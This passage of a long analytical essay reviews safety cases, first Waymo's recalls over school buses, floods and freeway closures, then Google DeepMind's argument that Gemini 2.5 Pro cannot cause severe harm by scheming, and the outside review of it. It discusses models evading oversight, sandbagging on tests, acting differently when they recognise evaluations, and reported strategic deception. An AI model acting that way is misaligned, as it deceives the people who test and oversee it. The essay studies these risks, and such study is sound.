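In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of these events. By 17 November, every affected car had software that prioritised staying put for a school bus over getting out of the way. On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo would file a recall in an email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), which mentioned 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, chose to file one on 2 December.

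Austin had unusually good evidence of the violations. All 519 of its school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for several hours each morning and afternoon until the company had a better fix, but Waymo refused. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

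Five of Austin's violations came between 5 November, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place, and 20 November. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because Waymo was still sending it out until 17 November. That doesn't explain the violations in December and January, which happened after the rollout ended.

In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. Waymo had therefore not connected the causes of at least eight Austin citations with the recall.

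The incident of 12 January shows one way this could happen. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Fixing the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because the car was right to request advice and then followed it. The design relied on a person to recognise a school bus remotely, just as Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer.

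Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully address the problem. NHTSA had similar doubts and in November 2026 began a review of the remedy, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

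Both statements can be true. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while NHTSA's review began almost a year after the repair, and Waymo's fleet had grown in between. The repair may therefore have lowered the rate of incidents per bus encountered even though most incidents happened after it, but those later incidents show that the repair was incomplete.

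Austin's police compared Waymo with other drivers. They had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, and about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo because its fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does. But a single ticket can teach a driver to stop for every school bus, and Waymo should have been able to teach its whole fleet at once.

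### Floods: the car saw the water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the road was in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

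Better sensors would not have helped, since the car had already detected the water. It responded wrongly, by slowing down instead of stopping. That response is on record, but the filing doesn't explain why Waymo chose it. Its engineers may have been reluctant to let a car stop on a fast road, where another driver could hit it from behind. They may also have wrongly assumed that floodwater would be shallow enough to drive through slowly, like a large puddle, though this is a guess.

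On the day of the event, Waymo reduced the approved domain for its whole fleet, using weather rules and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. NHTSA accepted the limits as an interim remedy and told Waymo to amend its filing once it had a final remedy.

The interim limits rely on a forecast instead of the car's judgement on the spot, so they depend on a new environment assumption, that Waymo can predict where and when faster roads will flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. If those floods came after the new limits, as the dates suggest, either Waymo failed to predict them or the limits did not cover those streets.

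### A year on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said at the time that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo is therefore unlikely to have forgotten about roadworks.

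In April 2024, a Waymo returning to its depot in San Francisco pulled over in a coned-off area by a freeway ramp, and five other Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closure. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that the car could not reroute because the only other route was the freeway, which Waymos could then use only with a human driver. The limit on the car's domain was therefore part of the problem.

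In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone and that police chased it. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June.

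Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that doesn't recognise a row of cones needs better perception. If it recognises the cones but steers between them to avoid something else, its priorities need to change, as did those of the cars that drove off to make way for school buses.

The June software was meant to correct both faults. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also worked to identify planned closures in advance and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that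 passenger rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July. In September Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin.

To confirm a repair like this with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, a company must watch them handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake. The calculation is the same as for the Nimrod's accident-free flying hours. The closures must also have the same variety of cones, signs, lighting and traffic as those the cars will meet later. Waymo can simulate many closures, but its engineers must first think of the awkward ones.

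On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder and stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their cars. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls finding a traffic break confusing at first but slowing down anyway, because the officer evidently didn't want anyone to pass.

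*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a human driver, saying that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department used powers it had adopted in April, which let it restrict part of a company's operations without withdrawing its permit. The ban has no end date, and Waymo must first show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company stopped freeway rides across the country on the same day but continued to test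 on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo's cars had 13 recorded incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts can't establish whether the June software made the cars safer per mile, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, its freeway service was larger by the autumn, and the two filings may count different things. But with 11 incursions in the autumn, the software clearly fell well short of solving the problem.

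The reason is less clear. Waymo blames the November events on "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The new closures may have looked different from the ones its engineers used to develop the repair, or the cars may have recognised them and still driven in.

All these events fit a broader assumption that a freeway lane is open unless the car recognises a reason why it is closed. Ramp signs, cones and weaving police cars are all exceptions, and each repair covered exceptions that Waymo had already met. Jackson's warning that general statements about the physical world have unlimited exceptions applies here. Waymo could instead have cars leave the freeway whenever they are unsure, but a car that often slows or stops in fast traffic creates other dangers.

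### Hand signals: an order the car lost sight of

The other November recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account, and Reuters confirms its main points.

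The Waymo saw the officer's signal and obeyed it, but behaved as if the instruction had ended when it lost sight of the officer. A human driver knows that the instruction still applies when a truck passes between them. The Waymo's designers may have assumed that a car would always be able to see the officer directing it. An engineer could have tested this on a closed track by parking a van between the car and a person acting as the officer.

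Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in filing to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The authorities help decide what counts as obeying a police officer, whereas a company can correct a flooded-road rule without consulting anyone.

### What the crash statistics cover

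Waymo bases its defence on its crash rates. Its *Safety Impact* compares those rates with human drivers' rates in five metropolitan areas, over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
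| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The comparison counts every crash of these kinds that involves a Waymo, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive. For injuries of any severity, Waymo also adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Waymo admits that no perfect comparison is available, but without the allowance, human drivers' rate of injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

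Waymo's robotaxis had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling.

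These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people on ordinary city streets than human drivers would. The totals include crashes in rare conditions, so the low average also limits how much harm those conditions can have caused so far. Any decision to take the cars off city streets should account for the injuries that human drivers would cause in their place.

However, the average provides very little information about closed freeway lanes, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Most of the events behind the recalls also caused no collision, so they don't add to the crash rate, even if a car came close to a road worker or a child.

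Rare conditions would be hard to see in the figures even if Waymo included every road. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs through some unusual condition, and that a Waymo there has serious crashes at 100 times the average human rate, or 21 per million miles. In 271.3 million miles, the fleet covers about 2,713 miles in that condition, and the expected number of serious crashes is

2,713 × 21 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.06

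The record would most likely contain none. Even if an analyst knew that none had occurred in those 2,713 miles, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 3/2,713, or about 1,100 per million miles, more than 5,000 times the human average.

A rate per mile also doesn't show whether failures cluster. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but Waymo's cars share software, so a road layout that causes an error in one car is likely to cause the same error in others. Seven cars drove into Bay Area construction zones on a single day. If Waymo puts more cars on the road, a rare fault can create danger in many places at once before anyone corrects it.

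### Monitoring assumptions on the road

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, addresses this by requiring developers to keep checking their safety cases after release. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman was its main author. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular tests. Developers are expected to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims and assumptions in the case. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

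For school buses, the claim might be that a car stays stopped until the bus has retracted its stop arm. Each early start is a defeater for the claim. The developer divides the number of early starts by the number of buses encountered. Suppose the safety case allows one early start in 100,000 encounters, and cars make three in the first 10,000. The claim is almost certainly false, and engineers can look for the cause before a child steps into a car's path.

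Waymo's filings describe monitoring of this kind. Its engineers noticed a rising rate of school-bus events and traced it to one software change. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the update of the last car. There were no injuries in that time, so tracking injuries alone would not have revealed the problem.

An indicator can reveal the effects of an assumption that nobody wrote down. Waymo could count the cars that passed school buses without suspecting the prediction software, but someone had to decide to count them. The car can't always supply the figures, because a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't report entering one. The developer needs an independent source, such as a list of planned closures, a remote assistant or a police report. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided one, and the school district's count kept rising after Waymo announced a repair.

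Field monitoring also finds problems only after the public has been exposed to them. A car in the water was the first sign that slowing down was the wrong response to a flood, and that car could have been carrying passengers.

### An audit of Aurora's safety case

Outside auditors can look for weaknesses earlier. In June 2026, Edge Case, an autonomous-systems safety company, announced the result of a three-month audit for Aurora, which operates driverless trucks. Edge Case examined the structure of Aurora's whole safety case and the evidence for a sample of claims that it chose itself. It had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. It compared the case with UL 4600, the car-electronics standard ISO 26262, NHTSA's guidance and industry recommendations, and concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

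This is more scrutiny than the Nimrod's safety case received from its independent adviser, which signed off reports without reading them. But Aurora hired Edge Case for the work, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that both companies disclosed this and said Urmson had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. That protects the audit from direct interference, but the auditors were still in the awkward position of judging a company whose chief executive helps oversee their own.

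Edge Case's announcement doesn't give the sample size or any weaknesses the auditors found, so a reader can't tell how thorough the audit was. Suppose a safety case has 500 basic claims, five of which rest on bad evidence. Auditors who check 50 at random will miss all five about 59% of the time. They can do better by concentrating on the claims that matter most, but an assumption that nobody wrote down won't be in any sample of written claims.

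Audits and field monitoring catch different mistakes. If Waymo's safety case had claimed that its cars stay stopped for school buses, auditors in July 2025 might have found good evidence for the claim, because the faulty software wasn't released until August. After that release, field monitoring would have been more useful. Auditors would have had a better chance of catching the problem with the flood rule, because they could have asked what a car does after it detects deep water on a fast road and learned that it slows down and drives on.

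## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

Outsiders could learn little from Edge Case's audit of Aurora, but both the safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro and a detailed criticism of it are public. Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops the Gemini models, published the safety case in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025). The paper argues that the model almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. In April 2026 a team of outside reviewers reported that this argument relied on assumptions about Google's organisation that the paper barely described.

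### An argument from inability

Proving that an AI model has no harmful aims is very hard, so Phuong and colleagues assume that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has unintended aims, and ask what harm it could then do. They focus on stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight without arousing suspicion, and situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the next major model, Google DeepMind says it expects severe harm to come from a model that sabotages code, research or people's decisions, and thinks a model would need both abilities to do so.

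The argument has three steps:

1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, this is

H → (S ∧ A), ¬(S ∧ A) ⊢ ¬H

where the arrow means "requires", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The conclusion follows, so any weakness has to be in the first two steps.

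The first step compares the model to an employee. According to Phuong and colleagues, ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. This is an environment assumption because it concerns the people and procedures around the model.

The second step relies on 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of awareness. In the stealth tests, the model must reach a hidden goal without raising suspicion. The awareness tests mostly check whether it notices a restriction in its own set-up and acts on that knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that Google ran on it, and Google describes its performance as broadly similar to the Gemini 2.5 models'. Not all the results for the earlier models were reassuring. Gemini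 2.5 Pro did better on two of the five stealth tests than the people Phuong and colleagues compared it with. In a test of influence over human decisions, models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

### Six reviewers and four person-months

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield developed with John Rushby and that applies Rushby's strict standard for ruling out doubts.

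The reviewers first studied the method. Each then read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. Many of the concerns in their final report came up in this first reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted them more easily.

The reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm" in the case, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found that the main claim was broader than the argument for it. Phuong and colleagues mostly discuss harm through scheming, but the claim at the top of their diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm by any route, "even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional and that the case relied on oversight to prevent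 the other kinds of harm.

### What the case leaves open about Google

The reviewers looked for a description of the system and its surroundings, and found very little.

| Question | Published answer | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | "AI model X" | Whether it includes tools, long-term memory and the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Who uses it? | "Internal deployment" | Which teams, for what tasks, and whether they work at DeepMind or anywhere in Google |
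| Who oversees it? | "Default oversight" | Who checks its work, how quickly they can step in and who can shut it down |
| How long does the case hold? | For immediate successors, within four months | What measured change in the model or its use would end it sooner |

The answer to the second question matters a lot. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. An assistant that helps maintain software on billions of phones could do far more damage than one that helps a few researchers write test programs. If "internal deployment" covers both uses, the same test scores have to support two very different claims.

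The reviewers drew their own model of the system to show what they would have expected. It has eleven components, including the language model, its memory, the software that assembles its instructions, the tools it can use, the monitors, and the people who assign and review its work. The reviewers say DeepMind's tests examine only the language model. This is slightly exaggerated, because in many of the tests the model worked as an agent on a computer and could edit files. But the tests did not reproduce the memory, permissions and monitoring that the model would have inside Google.

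These components matter because they can supply an ability that the model lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is running may not need to if its instructions describe the company's systems, or if its memory keeps what it learned last week. The safety case therefore depends on an assumption it omits, that the surrounding software adds little to the model's awareness or stealth. Phuong and colleagues warned that better supporting software might raise scores in future, but that warning does not cover the possibility that existing software already makes the deployed system more capable than the tested one.

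The four-month limit is a stated assumption about how fast the model will change. The reviewers note that Google is deliberately improving abilities that stealth and awareness depend on, such as planning and understanding what other people think, because customers want them. Waymo's school-bus fault also came from an ordinary software improvement. Gemini's improvements seem to have done little harm to the safety argument at first. Google repeated most of the tests for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about six months after publishing the case, and found notable gains on two awareness tests but no consistent improvement.

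Google has since filled in some of the missing detail in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a version of its safety policy dated ten days before the review. The framework defines internal deployment as release only to Google employees and singles out high-risk uses, such as building internal security systems or automating AI research. Once a model is stealthy and aware enough that Google cannot rule out that it could undermine human control, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from those uses. The policy still does not specify which teams use a given model or what oversight they apply.

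### Harm without scheming

The reviewers then looked for ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail. Two do not require the model to have harmful aims. In one, staff rely on the model so heavily that they no longer understand the systems it maintains and cannot tell when something has gone wrong. In the other, an employee gives the model too much access by mistake. The reviewers judged the first highly plausible without strong oversight and the second moderately plausible. These are opinions from a brainstorm by a team with no inside knowledge of Google's safeguards.

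The safety case's main claim covers all severe harm from the model, so the case can't leave out mistakes and over-reliance on the grounds that they are unrelated to scheming. That argument would work if the claim were limited to scheming. DeepMind could narrow the claim, as the reviewers recommend, but a manager deciding whether to use the model would then need other evidence about mistakes and over-reliance.

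The reviewers also objected that the second step of the argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. They wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. Lacking one is enough if the first step is true, so their objection makes sense only because they doubt that step. For example, a model with strong stealth but no situational awareness could still cause harm if someone gave it the relevant information.

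### Could an ordinary employee cause severe harm?

The first step depends on an explicit premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. In their diagram, Phuong and colleagues cite "threat modelling and examples" to support it. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with the analogy about employees. The reviewers also offered two counterexamples.

| | CrowdStrike | Knight Capital |
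|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2024 | 1 August 2012 |
| Cause | Faulty update to security software | Faulty release of trading software |
| Immediate effect | 8.5 million Windows computers affected | More than four million orders sent to the market in 45 minutes |
| Loss | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | More than $460 million |

In each case, someone with privileged access made a bad change, without needing stealth, and the usual checks failed to stop it. The CrowdStrike outage clearly exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half that. The Knight Capital case shows how quickly a faulty change can do damage, but it is not a counterexample by the reviewers' definition.

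Both events were accidents, so their relevance to sabotage is open to question, but they refute the premise as written because it makes no exception for accidents. They also show that a single change can pass through a company's normal procedures and cause enormous harm. If an engineer can get such a change approved by mistake, someone proposing it on purpose would not necessarily need exceptional stealth.

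But an accident shows only that checks sometimes fail. Companies make many software changes, and the few that cause disasters become famous. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of dangerous changes. If different people make 100 dangerous changes over several years, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A saboteur with one attempt would still have a 99% chance of being caught, and might lose their job. Oversight can therefore be a strong defence against a deliberate insider even at a company that has accidents.

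This defence is weaker for AI models. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may work faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm and produce more code than anyone can check carefully. They add that a company may trust it more than a person, or supervise it less to save money. A model that made many attempts would be closer to the case of the 100 changes than to that of the lone saboteur. Nobody has shown that these differences matter little, as the analogy with employees assumes.

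A third example, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is more directly about deliberate concealment. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of about €4.9 billion after a trader had hidden unauthorised positions from the bank. He pursued his own aims covertly, under ordinary oversight, and the loss was far above the threshold. Phuong and colleagues might reply that he was unusually skilled at hiding his trades. Without a definition of "top human-level stealth", it is hard to say whether he contradicts their premise or fits it.

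The counterexamples therefore refute the broad premise. They leave in doubt the narrower premise that oversight at Google would stop a model without exceptional stealth from deliberately causing severe harm. Evidence for that premise would have to come from Google, such as trials of how often its own reviewers catch dangerous changes. The outside reviewers asked for this kind of evidence.

### What the test results support

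Alongside this work, two members of the team weighed the test results. For each claim, they asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false, so a result equally likely either way was not evidence. They chose among five ratings, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation, and did not publish numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

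| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tests | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the awareness that these tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The two members found the exercise valuable but did not find the ratings directly useful. The reasons behind the ratings are more informative. The team thought that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. Failure on the fifth could equally have come from poor planning.

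Nine of the eleven awareness tests share a basic pattern, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a settings file. The team therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each independent test had an even chance of missing real awareness, three would all miss it one time in eight, compared with about once in 2,000 for eleven. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up in a model's memory over weeks.

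Any safety case that uses test results assumes that the tests are enough like deployment for the results to carry over. An AI model may break this assumption by recognising a test and acting differently. If it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its score shows only the least it can do. This is especially a problem for tests of awareness, because a model aware enough to sandbag would appear to lack awareness.

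Phuong and colleagues listed sandbagging among the weaknesses of their evidence, and the reviewers criticized them for taking no measures against it. Google DeepMind did check for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro. Its staff read test transcripts and found several in which the model identified its environment as artificial, but none in which it sandbagged. Automated checks rated 99.98% of the model's written reasoning as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about its answers. This evidence is useful and different in kind from the test scores, but it works only if any plan to sandbag would appear in the model's written reasoning.

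*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester deliberately searched for misbehaviour. Models that recognised the test usually behaved more safely, but sometimes misbehaved because of it. One reason, according to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, is that a model may treat the scenario as a puzzle to solve. Such tests therefore cannot establish even an upper limit on how often a model will misbehave in deployment. They measure what models choose to do, whereas DeepMind's safety case concerns what a model is able to do, but both assume that behaviour in tests carries over to real use.

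Even realistic tests could not support very high confidence. The reviewers note that engineers often have to show that a system capable of severe harm has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. By the calculation used for the Nimrod's flying record, showing this by testing would take about three billion trials without a failure. No other safety-critical industry relies on testing alone for such claims.

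### The three counter-cases

The reviewers ended with three arguments against the safety case. The first two, which draw on the findings already described, are that the tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities and that DeepMind has not justified its reliance on human oversight. The third is that deployment decisions should not depend on tests of the product alone, however good they are. A model may change after the tests, the testing software may contain faults, and managers under commercial pressure may relax the oversight the case depends on.

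Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a similar criticism of most safety cases for advanced AI. They observe that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with testing as one check among several, and not just because nothing crashed during testing. AI developers mostly argue from tests at the time of deployment and say less about how choices in training reduced the danger. This criticism fits DeepMind's case well. Tests of a finished model cannot show whether its developers could have trained it in a way that made dangerous abilities less likely.

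### How much the review proves

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not establish whether Google had a hazard list or a fuller description of its oversight that it chose not to publish. With closer contact, they say, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before doing anything else.

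It is also unclear whether Google ever meant the case to justify a deployment. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a piece of research. The public record points both ways:

- Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro when the safety case came out. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had not yet published the model's safety summary, although a spokesperson said it had tested the model before release.
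- The model's later safety summary cites the case.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no criteria for accepting the risk.
- In November 2025, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness.

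The last point suggests that the argument later influenced how Google judged a real risk, whatever its original purpose. The reviewers' stricter standard is reasonable for an argument used that way.

Phuong and colleagues had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' published list, including the speed of AI models, the small number of people in the human comparison and the risk of sandbagging. DeepMind published these doubts, whereas BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many entries in the Nimrod's safety case were unresolved. Most of the other ten defeaters concern the environment or the boundary of the system, which DeepMind's safety case had described least. One example is the information that the surrounding software gives the model.

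Some of the reviewers' complaints carry less weight. Several apply the notation rules of Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped create and that DeepMind had never agreed to follow. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps counter the original authors' bias but can introduce the opposite one. Their main findings don't depend on the notation or on this approach, because readers can check that the published paper doesn't specify which teams would use the model or what oversight they would apply.

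### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest comparison is METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has worked more closely with Anthropic than DeepMind's reviewers could with DeepMind. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) makes three main claims about its model Claude Opus 4. It claims that the model is unreliable on very complex tasks, is weak at deception on complex tasks and has no consistent dangerous goals. The first two claims resemble DeepMind's argument from inability. The third addresses whether the model has dangerous goals, a question DeepMind avoided, so the report does not rest entirely on the model's inability. METR reviewed that report in October 2025 and a later one, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026.

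In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen internal data for a related assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research.

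The pace of research is part of the environment of any safety case with a time limit. Suppose a developer expects, based on past progress, that its next models will stay below a dangerous level of ability for four months. If the pace doubles, they may reach that level in two. An outsider with only the published safety case can point out the assumption about pace, as DeepMind's reviewers did, but cannot measure the actual pace. Readers can check the DeepMind review against the published safety case, but the case lacks the internal facts needed to settle the dispute.

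### Stating where the system ends

In August 2026 some of the same people proposed a way to make such gaps easier to see. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a safety case state what is inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. The paper applies these recommendations to RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people, which wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

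| Position | Items in the RobotCorp case |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | The agent as RobotCorp has set it up, its permissions, checks on its code, monitoring, and safeguards on the robots |
| Environment | Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulators, and the person who makes the decision |
| Out of scope | Deliberate misuse by people, which a separate safety case would cover |

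DeepMind's safety case is about Gemini 2.5, while RobotCorp's treats the model as part of the environment. A customer has to make assumptions about the model and needs its developer's help to justify them. DeepMind's case could not help much because it relied on oversight at Google, which a customer does not get with the model. It also addressed only severe harm, which the reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp would not accept losses above $10 million or a single death. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to publish the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways do.

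Engineers can draw the system boundary more widely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) puts the whole of a typical AI developer inside the boundary, so the staff who oversee a model become part of the system under examination. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the boundary as relative, so a model and its safeguards can together become one component of a larger system, which then needs its own safety case. With a wider boundary, DeepMind would have to provide evidence that "default oversight" works instead of assuming it.

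A boundary can also hide problems if engineers leave awkward matters outside it. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety case holds only because someone has narrowed the definition of the system. In their own trial, for example, they compared the RobotCorp case with British government guidance on employees who turn against their organisations. They found that they had not considered whether the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff or help an outsider get into its systems. They had left misuse to the separate safety case, and admitted that this might have been a mistake in a real project. The twelve-week trial produced no evidence about whether RobotCorp's safeguards would work, so it shows that engineers can write such a description but not that doing so makes a system safer.

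## How reviewers search for missing assumptions, and how well the methods work

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case published a list of 20 defeaters, but nobody knows how many more a different team would have found. Engineers have proposed several methods to make such searches more systematic. These methods apply to any safety case, unlike counterexamples to an equation or stress tests on a processor.

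The warehouse robot is a convenient test case for these methods. Its analyst concluded that the robot could stop within 2 m, but overlooked the wet floor and the map program that can delay the braking software. A useful method should lead a reviewer to ask about both. This test makes every method look somewhat better than it is, because the right question is easy to spot when you already know the answer.

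### Control structures and unsafe commands

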